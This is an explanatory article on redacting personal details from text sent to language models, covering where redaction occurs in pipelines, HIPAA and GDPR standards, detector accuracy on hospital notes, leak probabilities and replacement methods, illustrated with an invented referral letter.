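# How redacting inputs changes what language models can reason about and what overseers can audit

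## What input redaction is and where it happens

Input redaction means removing or replacing identifying or sensitive details in text before it reaches a language model, a log or an outside reader. A hospital might take patients' names out of its notes before a cloud model summarises them, or a company might delete phone numbers from chatbot conversations before storing them. In medicine and US law, input redaction done to meet a privacy standard is usually called de-identification. The practice is older than language models and extends beyond medicine. *A Survey on Current Trends and Recent Advances in Text Anonymization* (Deußer, Sparrenberg et al., 2025) reviews systems for clinical notes, court decisions, call-centre transcripts, student forums and financial reports.

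The details that identify a person are often the same ones a model needs to answer well and an investigator later needs to find out why the model answered badly. How much redaction hinders the model or the investigator depends on what the organisation removes and when.

### A referral letter

Here is an invented letter from an American family doctor to a kidney specialist.

> March 24, 2026
>
> Dear Dr. Nasser,
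>
> Please see Marian Tolley, aged 61, the cathedral's stained-glass restorer. I started her on lisinopril for high blood pressure on March 4, 2026. A blood test at Port Alder General Hospital on March 18, 2026 showed a creatinine of 2.1 mg/dL. Mrs. Tolley feels well. Could the drug be the cause, or should we look for something else?
>
> Dr. Owen Pryce

A direct identifier is a detail that is enough by itself to single out one person, such as a full name, phone number or record number. "Marian Tolley" is a direct identifier, and so are the doctors' names, though they identify the doctors and not the patient.

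An indirect identifier, which researchers often call a "quasi-identifier", narrows down who a person is when combined with others. Millions of people are 61, but very few restore stained glass for a cathedral, and anyone in Port Alder who reads the job and the hospital together could probably name her. The European Data Protection Board's draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026) describe a street where many people wear black suits and many are walking dogs, but only one person is doing both.

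The drug and the test result are medical content that ordinarily identifies nobody, so a redactor should leave them in. But some of the identifiers are medical content too. Creatinine builds up in the blood when the kidneys filter poorly. Lisinopril can raise it within weeks, so the fourteen days between the first dose and the test matter. The job also matters, because restoring stained glass means handling lead, which damages kidneys. Redacting the dates and the job would remove both clues to Dr. Pryce's question.

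### Why organisations redact

The basic reason to redact a prompt before sending it to the model is that the prompt gets copied to several places. *Redacting Personal Data* (Yashwant, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) points out that it goes to the model's provider, into the application's own logs, and often into traces, the step-by-step records that engineers keep for debugging. Someone has to protect each copy and eventually delete it, and redacting first leaves less to protect in every copy.

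Far Eastern Memorial Hospital in Taiwan is a fairly typical medical case. *GPT-4o–Powered Preanesthetic AI* (Lin, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that fetches the next day's surgical schedule at midnight and has OpenAI's GPT-4o, running in a vendor's cloud, assess each patient's anaesthetic risk. Before any data leaves the site, the hospital's own machines replace patients' names with generic placeholders and reduce birth dates to the year. They keep age, sex and blood type because the assessment needs them. A contract also forbids the provider to train models on the data.

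Some hospitals run the model on their own premises, so there is no outside model provider to hide patient information from. *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records* (Griot, Vanderdonckt and Yuksel, 2025) reports a one-month pilot of this approach with 28 physicians at a European university hospital, using the open-weight model Qwen3-235B.

Professional ethics puts pressure on law offices to redact inputs. Under an Alaska ethics opinion, lawyers should "anonymize" prompts containing a client's facts before entering them into a general consumer chatbot, according to NWSidebar's *New Alaska Ethics Opinion on Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512, as JOLT Digest reads it, instead requires a client's informed consent before a lawyer enters their information into a self-learning tool, whose later outputs might reveal it.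 In late August 2026, California legislators sent the governor a bill that would bar lawyers from entering private client information into a nonconfidential AI tool, according to California Courts Newsroom's *Use AI?* (2026).

It isn't settled whether lawyers must redact client information when the AI tool is secure. The Ohio Board of Professional Conduct's *Artificial Intelligence for Lawyers and Judicial Officers* (2026) is nonbinding advice written by staff. According to Ohio Employer Law Blog's *Ohio's new ethics guide* (2026), it answers both yes and no on whether lawyers may disclose client information to AI platforms. If lawyers must always anonymise, according to the post, it is unclear why the advice discusses secure platforms.

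Input redaction happens at large scale in customer service. *Navigating the LLM Landscape* (Bansal and Wang, 2024) describes the internal gateway that Uber uses for its language-model requests. Before sending a request to an outside vendor's model, the gateway replaces names, phone numbers and other personal details with placeholders. One use of the gateway is summarising chats for support agents, and InfoQ (2024) reports that it handles about 20 million of these summaries a week.

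Salesforce, which sells customer-service software, still redacts prompts for features such as suggested service replies but has switched redaction off for its AI agents. Salesforce's *LLM Data Masking* explains that redaction added delay and interfered with the agents' planning, and that many customers reported less accurate responses with it on. An agent that has to find accounts similar to a given one, for example, needs to know something about that account. For agents, Salesforce now relies on access controls and on agreements under which the big model providers retain no customer data. The company has an interest in making its agents look good, but it also has an interest in looking careful with data, so its admission has some credibility.

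### The pipeline in order

The first step is detection, in which software scans the text and marks the stretches that look like identifiers. Yashwant and colleagues combine three methods. A rule searches for the name of the person already on record, text patterns catch anything with a fixed format, such as a phone number, and a named-entity model, a program trained to spot names, finds people who are not on record. In the letter, a clinic's software would already have Marian Tolley's name and could catch dates with a pattern, but it might need the model to find Dr. Nasser.

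Detectors make two kinds of mistake, and each has its own measure:

- Recall is the share of the identifiers present that the detector finds.
- Precision is the share of the items the detector removes that really were identifiers.

Suppose the letter contains nine identifying details: three names, three dates, the hospital, the age and the job. A detector removes the names, the dates and the hospital but misses the age and the job. It also removes "lisinopril" because it looks like a surname. Recall is 78%, because the detector found 7 of the 9 identifiers, and precision is 88%, because 7 of the 8 items it removed were identifiers. Low recall exposes people. Low precision damages the text, as in an example from Salesforce's *Explore Large Language Model Data Masking*, where the software mistakes a ten-digit sales order number for a US phone number and the model has to summarise an order whose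 number has been masked. Both figures also depend on what we count as an identifier, which is partly a legal question.

The software then replaces what it found, commonly in one of three ways. Blanking replaces every item with the same marker, so the letter opens "Dear [REDACTED], please see [REDACTED]". Numbered placeholders show the type of information and distinguish one person from another, as in "Dear PERSON-1, please see PERSON-2". Surrogates are realistic false values, such as another name or a shifted date, so Dr. Nasser becomes Dr. Holt and Marian Tolley becomes Joyce Amery. Vendors' descriptions can be inconsistent. For example, one Salesforce page describes fictional but realistic substitutes, while another shows a numbered placeholder.

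If someone will need the original values later, the software also stores a key table that links each placeholder or surrogate to the value it replaced. A key table may work for only one request. For example, Uber's gateway numbers people in order of appearance, so the same person may be number 0 in one request and number 1 in the next.

The organisation then sends the redacted text to the model, which answers in the same redacted terms. If the model answers that PERSON-2 may need to stop the drug, the software restores the name by looking up PERSON-2 in the key table and putting "Marian Tolley" back before Dr. Pryce reads the answer. The Taiwanese hospital does the equivalent by attaching each result to the right patient record inside its own database.

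Anyone who holds the key table can reverse the redaction, so where it is stored matters a lot. One hospital research protocol, *Identification and prediction of patients eligible for augmented rehabilitation*, keeps the list linking patients to study codes in a separate encrypted file at the hospital, which the analysts working on the data elsewhere cannot access.

The application then stores the prompt and the answer in a log, which may hold the original text, the redacted text or both. Engineers need this log for replay, which means running a model again on the recorded input to see whether it repeats a fault and why. Laws vary on how long the organisation must keep the log and how soon it must delete it.

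The last step is disclosure. When a researcher, regulator, auditor or opposing party in a lawsuit asks for the records, the organisation may redact them again before handing them over. The danger at this stage is re-identification, which means working out who a person is from text stripped of identifiers.

### Three points at which redaction can happen

An organisation can redact text before the model reads it, before storing the log, before giving a record to an outsider, or at more than one of these points. Who has seen the original depends on when the redaction happened, but a reader cannot tell this from the word "redacted" on a document.

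| Point of redaction | What the model reads | Who sees the original |
|---|---|---|
| Before the model reads the text | Redacted text | The organisation's own staff and systems, plus anyone who reads a log that copies the request before redaction |
| Before the log is stored | Original text | The user, the model and its provider, but not later readers of the log |
| Before a record goes to an outsider | Original text, unless an earlier step changed it | The user, the model, its provider and insiders with access to the log, but not the outsider |

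In the design that Yashwant and colleagues tested, the redactor sits between the code that assembles the prompt and the code that calls the model. The provider, the logs and the traces therefore all receive the same placeholder text, but not every product works this way.

Amazon's Bedrock service, through which companies use various vendors' models, offers a filter that masks personal details in prompts. According to AWS's *Remove PII from conversations by using sensitive information filters*, the masking covers what goes to the model and what comes back, but if the customer has turned on request logging, the log always holds the original request. The filter also runs inside Amazon's cloud, so Amazon's service has received the original even if the model has not. The log is useful to an investigator, but a privacy officer might wrongly assume that turning on masking also keeps personal details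 out of it.

The same filter does not cover what the model passes to a tool, such as a database lookup, or what the tool returns. If a model looked up Mrs. Tolley's chart, her name would reach it unmasked, even if the filter had masked it in the prompt. This gap matters more as models do more of their work through tools.

Several monitoring products have a separate setting for redaction before storage. Grafana's toolkit can scan messages and tool results for passwords and similar secrets just before exporting them to storage, if developers turn this on. LangChain's gateway has one setting for what it removes before a request reaches the model's provider and another for whether it stores the text of requests at all. When redaction happens only at storage, the log differs from the model's input. Somebody who reads "[REDACTED], aged 61" cannot tell from the log alone what name the model saw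 or whether the name affected the answer.

Redaction before disclosure preserves the most information, because the organisation still has the original unless it deletes it, and a person with the right authority can consult it. The outsider has only the altered copy and generally has to trust the organisation about what it altered.

### What counts as de-identified

In the United States, the main standard for redacting medical text comes from the Privacy Rule under the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA). The rule binds health care providers, health plans and the firms that process data for them. It allows two ways to de-identify data, and HHS, the US health department, publishes the guidance on them.

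The first, Safe Harbor, is a list of 18 types of identifier to remove:

- names, places smaller than a state, and all parts of dates except the year, along with ages over 89
- phone numbers, fax numbers, email addresses, web addresses and IP addresses
- Social Security, medical record, health plan, account, and certificate or licence numbers
- vehicle identifiers, device identifiers, biometric identifiers such as fingerprints, and full-face photographs
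- any other unique number, characteristic or code

The list covers identifiers of the patient and of the patient's relatives, employers and household members. The first three digits of a postal code may stay if the area they cover has more than 20,000 people. The organisation must also not actually know that what remains could identify the patient.

Safe Harbor would redact the letter in a slightly odd way. It would remove Marian Tolley's name and reduce all three dates to "2026", which would erase the fourteen-day gap. Her age would stay, and both doctors' names could too, because the rule does not require anyone to remove providers' names. The hospital's name is harder to decide because it includes a town. HHS would let an unexplained "Newark, NJ" stay in a patient's notes, but in that case the reader can't tell what the place refers to. Occupation is not a separate item on Safe Harbor's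 list, but HHS says an organisation must remove a job that plainly identifies the patient, such as "former president of the State University". The cathedral's stained-glass restorer looks like a similar case.

Under the second route, expert determination, someone with the right statistical training must determine that the risk of the expected recipient identifying a patient is very small, even using other reasonably available information, and must document the analysis. An expert could in principle keep the fourteen-day gap and drop the hospital instead. Once text qualifies by either route, the Privacy Rule no longer restricts it, although HHS accepts that some risk of identification remains.

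HIPAA also lets an organisation assign codes to records and keep a key table so that it can re-identify the records later. The codes must not be derived from information about the patient, and the organisation must not disclose how to reverse them.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) distinguishes pseudonymised data from anonymous data. Under Article 4(5), data are pseudonymised when nobody can attribute them to a specific person without additional information, such as a key table, and the holder keeps that information separate and protected. Pseudonymised data are still personal data, so the GDPR applies to them. It does not apply to anonymous data, which relate to no identified or identifiable person.

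EDPB (2025) took a strict view of who must be unable to identify a person before data count as anonymous. It treated pseudonymised data as personal even when another party keeps the additional information needed to identify people. Under the draft guidelines that the EDPB adopted for public consultation in July 2026, the answer depends more on who holds the data. The same text can be personal data for a hospital and anonymous for an independent research institute that receives it, provided the institute has no realistic means of identifying anyone. If a contractor processes data on a client's behalf and the client can identify the people, the data are personal for the contractor too, even if the contractor cannot identify them.

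That last rule probably covers much of what hospitals now call anonymisation. *Expert-Rated Documentary Quality of AI-Assisted Hospital Discharge Reports* (Velásquez-Villegas, Alonso Solís and colleagues, 2026) studies a system at a Spanish hospital that strips identifiers on a local server, has GPT-4.1 draft the discharge report in the cloud, and returns the draft to the hospital's records, where the responsible physician checks and signs it. The hospital must know whose report it is for the physician to sign it. So if the cloud company acts on the hospital's instructions, the text it handles would count as personal data under the draft guidelines, even though the company never receives a patient's name. The paper calls the design "GDPR-oriented" and says that this does not amount to certified compliance.

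## Finding the identifiers: how detectors work and how much they miss

A redactor can only replace what its detector finds. Published recall figures range from under 15% to 100%, and the same detector's recall can halve on a different set of notes.

### How each kind of detector works

Pattern rules are the simplest detectors. Each rule describes the shape of a piece of text, such as three digits, two digits and four digits joined by hyphens for a US Social Security number, and the software removes whatever fits. A rule can also check nearby words. The redactor that Yashwant and colleagues built treats a date as a date of birth only if it follows "DOB" or "Date of birth", so it keeps the years of employment on a résumé. Patterns can't pick out a name like Marian Tolley, because it has the same shape as any other pair of capitalised words. A rule that removed every such pair would also remove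 job titles and company names.

Dictionary detectors compare words with lists of first names, surnames, towns and hospitals. They find names that no pattern could, but a list can't show whether "May" is a month or a name, and the detectors miss names that aren't listed. A national list might well omit Port Alder General Hospital. Local lists can help a lot. Burkin (2026), in *A local language model layered with rule-based and neural detectors*, ran the rule-based tool deid on the nursing notes it was built for and found that the tool's hospital list raised recall by 11 points.

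A trained token classifier uses context to find identifiers. It splits the text into tokens (words or pieces of words), and a neural network labels each one as, for example, "start of a name", "continuation of a name" or "not an identifier". The network learns from notes in which people have marked the identifiers by hand. It can label "Nasser" as a name because the word follows "Dear Dr.", even if no Nasser appeared in its training notes. Many of these classifiers are based on BERT, a small language model that Google released in 2018.

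A prompted language model needs no marked notes. The operator describes the identifiers, perhaps adds a few examples, and asks for either the whole text with placeholders in it or a list of items to remove. A model that returns the whole text may also change it. In *Benchmarking transformer-based models for medical record de-identification* (Kuo, Soltan and colleagues, 2025), Google's small Gemma-7B was used to redact British hospital records, and its output included invented injuries and treatment advice. Burkin asks for a list instead. Ordinary software then searches the note for each item and discards any it doesn't find.

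The big advantage of prompting is that the operator can describe local identifiers. Palacios, Neeley and colleagues (2026), in *Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI*, ran eight language models on 100 notes from the children's cancer service at Texas Children's Hospital. With a prompt listing HIPAA's 18 types of identifier, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 missed 61 identifiers specific to the hospital, such as the abbreviation "TCH" and the names of buildings. A longer prompt that named these kinds of identifier cut the misses to 13. But the model also removed more medical text, which lowered precision from 88% to 81%. Adding examples of what to keep raised it only to 83%. The researchers wrote the longer prompts after studying errors on these same notes, so the gain would probably be smaller at another hospital.

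Most serious systems layer several detectors and remove whatever any of them finds. Burkin measured the layers separately on intensive-care nursing notes:

| Detector | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Patterns alone | 25.7% | 87.1% |
| Classifier trained on clinical notes | 87.0% | 58.3% |
| Language model (Gemma 4, run locally) | 95.6% | 87.6% |
| All three together | 98.7% | 56.2% |

The classifier helped mainly by finding 19 of the 23 place names that the language model had missed. But almost half of what the full stack removed was not an identifier.

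Using a second step to check the first has worked less well. When Burkin had the language model review its own findings, it discarded about a quarter of the real identifiers. Review helped only when Burkin limited it to the classifier's findings other than places and organisations, where it raised precision by 12 points and lost two identifiers. Palacios and colleagues tried 14 setups with multiple models or passes, and none beat a single well-written prompt on F1, which combines recall and precision.

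### What detection costs in time

Yashwant and colleagues timed four redactor designs on 100 invented résumés, each containing nine identifiers. All four start by removing the applicant's own name, which the system already has. The design that used only patterns for everything else typically took 0.20 milliseconds per résumé and found 88.9% of the identifiers. The other three found all of them. Presidio, Microsoft's free redaction toolkit, adds a named-entity model from the open-source library spaCy, and this design took 37.6 milliseconds. A hybrid that used Presidio only for names and patterns for the rest took 30.2 milliseconds. A second hybrid, which called the spaCy model directly with its unneeded parts switched off, took 13.5 milliseconds.

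The language-model call that follows takes about nine seconds, and even the slowest design adds only 0.4% to the wait, so speed is a poor reason to rely on patterns alone. The main exception is a service that restarts for each request, because Presidio takes five seconds to load.

The perfect scores were easier to achieve because every résumé followed one template, the names of the applicants' references came from a list of five, and the researchers had added a stop-list to keep the software from mistaking the "jack" in "pallet jack" for a person. Palacios and colleagues tried a similar combination of spaCy and patterns on their cancer notes. It found 77% of the identifiers, but only 34% of what it removed were identifiers, because it mistook drugs, diagnoses and body parts for names.

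Speed matters more for archives. Zambare, Aghakasiri and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fair and Efficient De-identification*, ran detectors on data-centre graphics chips. Presidio processed about 4,900 words a second and the BERT-type classifiers between 1,500 and 2,400, while a language model with 70 billion parameters processed ten. At those speeds, 100 discharge summaries would take Presidio half a minute and the language model three and a half hours.

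Stanford's medical archive holds about 158 billion tokens of clinical text. Posada, Datta and colleagues (2026) estimate in *SHIELD* that running all of it through Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash would cost at least $694,000. Instead, they had Gemini label about 13,000 notes and trained a small classifier on those labels. The classifier runs on the hospital's own machines, but its average recall across nine types of identifier is 0.81, compared with 0.90 for Gemini.

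### Results on hospital notes

Kuo and colleagues ran one of the broader clinical tests, on 3,650 records from an NHS hospital group in Oxford. The records included radiology and pathology reports, which older test collections mostly lack. Two clinicians marked the identifiers, which made up about one word in 27.

| Detector | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| One clinician, scored against another | 0.986 | 0.967 |
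| Microsoft's Azure de-identification service | 0.950 | 0.928 |
| GPT-4, prompted with ten examples | 0.924 | 0.874 |
| AnonCAT, a trained classifier, fine-tuned locally | 0.850 | 0.978 |
| Llama 3 8B, prompted with five examples | 0.990 | 0.077 |

The Llama row shows why a detector shouldn't be judged by recall alone. Llama had higher recall than the clinicians, but about 12 of every 13 words it removed were harmless, including some diagnoses.

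Fine-tuning improved AnonCAT's overall performance but made it worse at finding names. Before fine-tuning, it found only 24% of phone numbers, because the hospital's internal extensions and pager numbers had formats that were new to it. After the researchers trained it further on 365 local examples, it found 99% of phone numbers, but its recall on names fell from 98.1% to 78.5%. Kuo and colleagues suggest that the new training may have overwritten some of the old. A hospital that checked only the overall score could have deployed a detector that misses about one name in five. Even high recall on names is little evidence of how well AnonCAT finds patients' names, because only 31 of the 6,901 names in the records belonged to patients, and nearly all the others belonged to staff.

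GPT-4 also did better on pathology reports (F1 of 0.949), which follow a template, than on free-form reports of bone and joint X-rays (F1 of 0.672).

Newer language models do better on harder text. On the Texas cancer notes, Sonnet 4.6 found 96.0% of the identifiers at 88.3% precision, while TiDE, Stanford's purpose-built system, found 75.9%. The comparison is a bit unfair to TiDE, which normally receives a list of each patient's details but did not here. On a second set of notes from the same hospital, however, supplying the list made almost no difference to TiDE's performance, and its F1 came within three points of the best language model's.

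All these figures count identifiers. Dorémus, Russon and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing Moderate-Sized Language Models for Reliable Patient Data Deidentification*, also counted whole notes, scoring a note as a success only if the model removed every identifier in it. They fine-tuned three small language models on notes by triage nurses at Bordeaux University Hospital's emergency department and tested them on 3,000 more, of which 935 contained identifiers. The best model, Mistral 7B, found 96.3% of the identifiers but fully cleaned only 93.3% of the 935 notes. In 44 of the 63 notes it failed on, it missed a place, usually the name of a clinic or other institution, often abbreviated. It missed people's names in only four notes, and just one of those names was a patient's.

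### From missed identifiers to leaking documents

The gap between the two Bordeaux figures is small because the notes are short and contain about two identifiers each. In longer documents it becomes very large. Suppose a document contains $n$ identifiers and the detector finds each one with probability $r$, independently of the others. The chance that it finds them all is $r^n$, so the chance that at least one gets through is

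$$1 - r^n$$

With 20 identifiers in a note and a recall of 0.95, the chance of missing at least one is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. The table also includes the average number of identifiers per note for Bordeaux (two) and for the Texas cancer notes (about 55).

| Recall | 2 identifiers | 20 identifiers | 55 identifiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 10% | 64% | 94% |
| 0.99 | 2% | 18% | 42% |
| 0.999 | 0.2% | 2% | 5% |

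A detector would need a recall of about 0.9995 to keep the risk below 1% for a document with 20 identifiers. None of the detectors above achieved that on a full set of hospital notes.

The formula is only a rough guide, because real misses are not independent. Recall determines the average number of misses per document, but not how they are spread across documents. At a recall of 0.95, documents with 20 identifiers average one miss each. The detector could miss every identifier in 5% of the documents and none in the rest, or it could miss exactly one in each document. So anywhere from 5% to 100% of the documents could leak at the same recall.

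The résumé test is an example of the worst case. The pattern-only redactor leaked something from every résumé, whereas the formula predicts leaks from 65% of them for nine identifiers at 88.9% recall. Each résumé named one reference, whose name was neither on record nor in a recognisable format. The redactor missed that name in each résumé and caught everything else.

Misses cluster for several reasons. The detector may be unable to find a whole type of identifier, as with the references. A surname it fails to recognise may appear ten times in the same record. Sometimes the detector fails on an entire document. In 29 of the 63 failed Bordeaux notes, the model returned "ANONYMOUS", its signal that a note contains no identifiers, so every identifier in those notes stayed. This did limited damage in Bordeaux, but it would do much more in a ten-page discharge summary. The formula happens to work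 well for the Bordeaux notes, predicting that 7.4% will leak when 6.7% did.

Different detectors also tend to miss the same things, which limits the benefit of layering them. If the misses of Burkin's classifier and language model were independent, the two together would miss 13% of 4.4%, or about 0.6% of identifiers, but they missed 1.3%. Palacios and colleagues found that their four best language models shared a fifth of their misses, mostly ambiguous partial dates and local identifiers.

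### Moving a detector to a new hospital

A detector's recall on one set of notes often does not carry over to another. Moore, Ranisau and colleagues (2023), in *Pyclipse, a library for deidentification of free-text clinical notes*, ran six open-source detectors on six collections of notes. Every detector did worse than its developers had reported, even on the same test collection. Part of the reason is a difference in scoring. The developers of one tool, Philter, had deleted from the answer key the items that HIPAA lets an organisation keep, such as professions and ages under 90, while Moore and colleagues left them in.

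A detector can miss many more names in notes unlike those it was developed on. One classifier, trained on a standard research collection, found 72% of the names in that collection's test notes but only 39% of those in nursing notes from a Boston intensive-care unit. Two dictionary tools found 97% of the Boston names, but their developers had built them on notes from that hospital, so the comparison favored them. On radiology reports from Toronto's Hospital for Sick Children, the same two tools found 50% and 57% of the names, and the classifier found 14%. Moore and colleagues suspect that the classifier relied on names appearing at the top of a document next to the record number, as they usually did in its training notes.

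When a detector is used on unfamiliar notes, its recall falls more for some types of identifier than for others. The small classifier that Posada and colleagues trained at Stanford found 79% of hospital names in Stanford's notes and 39% in an outside collection. Dates have much the same form everywhere, and the classifier found 94% of them in both general notes and radiology reports. Places other than hospitals were hard to find even in Stanford's notes, where none of the four large language models in the study found more than 66% of them.

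Zambare and colleagues report a more encouraging result. A BERT classifier trained on American discharge summaries kept a recall of 0.98 on Canadian referral letters. But the real identifiers had been removed from both sets of notes, and the researchers had replaced them with invented American ones from the same software library. The test therefore shows that the classifier can handle a new style of note, but not that it can handle another hospital's names, abbreviations and phone extensions, which is where the other detectors failed.

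### Errors in the answer key

The obvious remedy is for each hospital to test a detector on its own notes, but people must first mark every identifier in a set of those notes, and they can miss some. Every disagreement between the Oxford clinicians arose because one of them had missed an identifier. In Bordeaux, two experts marked each note and a third settled their disagreements, yet the language models still found nine identifiers that the experts had not marked, though nine out of 1,928 hardly changes the results.

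The Texas key was less complete. The language models removed 414 items that the key did not list, and the scoring counted these as mistakes. Palacios and colleagues asked an expert to judge 49 of the items in context, drawn from the ten notes with the largest discrepancies. The expert ruled that all 49 were real identifiers. They involved only 22 local terms, including hospital abbreviations, building names and codes for operating rooms. Marking those terms wherever they occurred added 227 identifiers to the 1,531 already in the key for those notes. With the corrected key, Sonnet 4.6's recall on those notes, using the basic HIPAA prompt, fell from 97.2% to 84.7%.

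Identifiers missing from the answer key distort both recall and precision. If the annotator and the detector both miss an identifier, measured recall doesn't fall. If only the detector finds it, the correct detection counts as a false positive and lowers measured precision. An incomplete key therefore favours less thorough detectors. On the original key, Sonnet 4.6 had its best F1 with the basic prompt. On the corrected key, it had its best F1 with the prompt that named local identifiers and gave examples of what to keep.

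The 12-point drop probably overstates the problem for the full set of 100 notes, since the researchers chose the ten worst. It also depends on counting "TCH" as an identifier. Palacios and colleagues argue that it falls under HIPAA's catch-all for any other unique characteristic or code, and that a named specialist hospital, a rare diagnosis and a date can together single out a child. That seems right for notes that leave the hospital's control without a label saying where they came from. A reader who already knows that the notes come from Texas Children's learns nothing from "TCH", though the name of a building or an operating room could still help narrow down who the patient is.

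### Unequal recall across names

An average recall can also hide worse protection for some people than for others. Zambare and colleagues took English-language discharge summaries and inserted names, addresses, phone numbers and similar details typical of five other language backgrounds. A BERT classifier trained on American identifiers had found 99% of them, but it found 83% of the French identifiers, 80% of the Mandarin and Hindi ones, 77% of the Spanish ones and 75% of the Bengali ones. By the formula above, a drop in recall from 0.99 to 0.80 raises the chance of a leak in a document with 20 identifiers from 18% to 99%. The drop can't be attributed to names alone, because the addresses and phone formats changed too.

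The 70-billion-parameter language model was much more consistent across groups, with recall of at least 0.95 for each, but it also removed a lot of harmless text. Retraining the BERT-type classifiers on all the language backgrounds was cheaper and raised recall above 0.99 for every group. Leaving out the group under test usually lowered recall by only a point or two, so some variety in the training notes seems to help with names from backgrounds not included. However, all the identifiers came from one software library's lists, and real names are more varied.

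The evidence on gender is mixed. Zambare and colleagues found almost no gap in recall between men's and women's names, with differences generally under five points. They cite a 2023 study of only patients' names, by Xiao and colleagues, that found disparities by gender and race in most of the methods it evaluated.

Hospitals may find it hard to check this on their own notes. Palacios and colleagues report no results by patient group, because the attributes that would define the groups were among the identifiers they were removing, and they never extracted those attributes.

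### RedactionBench and identifiers that depend on context

Whether a detail is an identifier can depend on the document, but the tests so far treat it as fixed. A phone number that is harmless in a public directory may not be harmless in a medical record. *REDACTIONBENCH* (Brynjólfsson, Jayakrishnan and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at A10 Networks, a network security company, presents a benchmark built around this problem. Its 200 documents range from tax forms and discharge summaries to emails and server logs. About half derive from real documents, and the rest are synthetic.

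The benchmark has two kinds of label. Mandatory items, such as passwords, must go whatever the context. Contextual items could reasonably go or stay. A model's R-Score on a document is

$$R = \frac{\text{coverage of mandatory items}}{\text{number of mandatory items} + \text{contextual penalties} + \text{false-positive penalties}}$$

Each mandatory item adds its covered share to the numerator. A contextual item carries no penalty if the model covers all or none of it, but a partly covered one adds its uncovered share to the denominator. Each stretch of harmless text that the model removes adds 1 to the denominator, or 2 if the model removes all the text between two labelled items.

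Suppose a document has ten mandatory items. A model covers eight completely and half of a ninth, so the numerator is 8.5. It covers 60% of one contextual item, for a penalty of 0.4, and removes one harmless word and one entire gap, for a combined penalty of 3. The R-Score is 8.5 / (10 + 0.4 + 3), or 0.63.

Brynjólfsson and colleagues scored 35 models. Frontier language models from Anthropic, OpenAI and others did best, averaging 0.71 when the researchers framed redaction as a file-editing task. These models were from the first half of 2026, so newer ones may do better. OpenAI's Privacy Filter, a small downloadable model built to find personal details, scored 0.58, level with the best BERT-type classifier. The best of the small generative models scored 0.45.

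Privacy Filter scores much lower on hospital notes than on its general benchmark. Burkin ran it with its default settings on two sets of hospital notes, and it found 33% of the identifiers in one and 29% in the other. On synthetic clinical search queries it found 70%. A hospital that chose it because of its general benchmark score would leave most identifiers in its notes.

To see what people would redact, Brynjólfsson and colleagues gave excerpts from some of the documents to 85 American graduates. The participants redacted 89.4% of the mandatory items and left 94.1% of the harmless stretches alone, but they redacted only 47.7% of the contextual items. That last figure is the share of contextual items redacted, not a rate of disagreement, although the paper's abstract describes it as a failure to agree. On a separate measure of disagreement, two participants judging the same contextual item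 disagreed 33% of the time, compared with 18% for mandatory items and 10% for harmless text. Some people removed nearly every contextual item and others hardly any.

On the documents from this study, the participants' majority choices scored 0.77, while the frontier models averaged 0.81. People lost points mostly by redacting imprecisely and by removing too much. The models' higher average means they matched the benchmark's labels more closely, but for contextual items those labels accept either redacting or keeping the text. In any document with at least one mandatory item, a redactor could score a perfect 1.0 while leaving every contextual detail in place. The benchmark does not yet test whether a reader could identify someone from what remains, which Brynjólfsson and colleagues leave to future versions.

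## Replacing the identifiers: what each method keeps and destroys

After a detector marks the identifiers, the software replaces them. Whether a reader can still tell if lisinopril caused Marian Tolley's test result depends on the replacement. The table shows the middle of the referral letter, slightly shortened, under each of the common methods.

| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Blanking | Please see [REDACTED], aged [REDACTED], the [REDACTED]. I started her on lisinopril on [REDACTED]. A blood test on [REDACTED] showed a creatinine of 2.1 mg/dL. [REDACTED] feels well. |
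| Type labels | Please see [PERSON], aged [AGE], the [JOB]. I started her on lisinopril on [DATE]. A blood test on [DATE] showed a creatinine of 2.1 mg/dL. [PERSON] feels well. |
| Numbered placeholders | Please see PERSON-2, aged AGE-1, the JOB-1. I started her on lisinopril on DATE-2. A blood test on DATE-3 showed a creatinine of 2.1 mg/dL. PERSON-2 feels well. |
| Surrogates, each chosen separately | Please see Joyce Amery, aged 61, the theatre's costume maker. I started her on lisinopril on September 9, 2025. A blood test on June 2, 2025 showed a creatinine of 2.1 mg/dL. Mrs. Amery feels well. |
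| Surrogates with consistent date shifting | The same, but with lisinopril on November 26, 2025 and the blood test on December 10, 2025. |
| Generalisation | Please see a patient in her sixties who works in a skilled craft. I started her on lisinopril in March 2026. A blood test in March 2026 showed a creatinine of 2.1 mg/dL. The patient feels well. |
| Added noise, with placeholders for the rest | Please see PERSON-2, aged 63, the JOB-1. I started her on lisinopril on March 9, 2026. A blood test on March 15, 2026 showed a creatinine of 1.9 mg/dL. PERSON-2 feels well. |
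| Full rewriting by a model | A woman in her early sixties whose work exposes her to lead had a creatinine of 2.1 mg/dL two weeks after starting lisinopril. She feels well. |

Numbered placeholders distinguish people, provided the software recognises that "Marian Tolley" and "Mrs. Tolley" are the same person. They don't show the chronological order of dates, because the numbers follow the order in which the dates appear in the letter. DATE-1, at the top, is the latest of the three. A reader therefore can't infer from "DATE-2" and "DATE-3" that the drug came before the test.

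*On the Impact of Anonymization on the Performance of Large Language Models* (Deußer, Hahnbück et al., 2026) also tested masking, which turns "London" into "Lo****", and fixed random strings, which replace it with the same string, such as "Xj92Lp", wherever it occurs. Methods that kept different people and places distinguishable generally reduced the model's accuracy less than blanking or type labels did. But masking reveals the first letters of a name, which may be enough to identify someone in a small town.

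Surrogates make the letter read naturally, so their errors are hard to notice. When the surrogate dates are chosen separately, the bad test comes three months before the drug, and a careful specialist would wrongly rule the drug out. Blanking the dates would withhold the timing but not mislead the specialist. Consistent date shifting fixes this by moving every date by the same amount, here 98 days into the past, which keeps the fourteen-day gap.

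Full rewriting can keep both of the letter's clues without stating a date or a job, but only if the model is told that they matter. *Adaptive Text Anonymization* (Loiseau, Sileo and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which the operator specifies what to protect and what to preserve, and a locally run model refines its own instructions over many rounds of scoring. What to preserve varies a lot between the paper's tasks. For example, a rewritten biography must reveal the person's occupation but not their name, while a rewritten medical exam question must lead to the right diagnosis but hide the author's writing style.

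Rewriting is risky because the model can add details that weren't in the original. Dr. Pryce never mentioned lead, and if Marian Tolley works only with lead-free materials, the rewritten letter is false.

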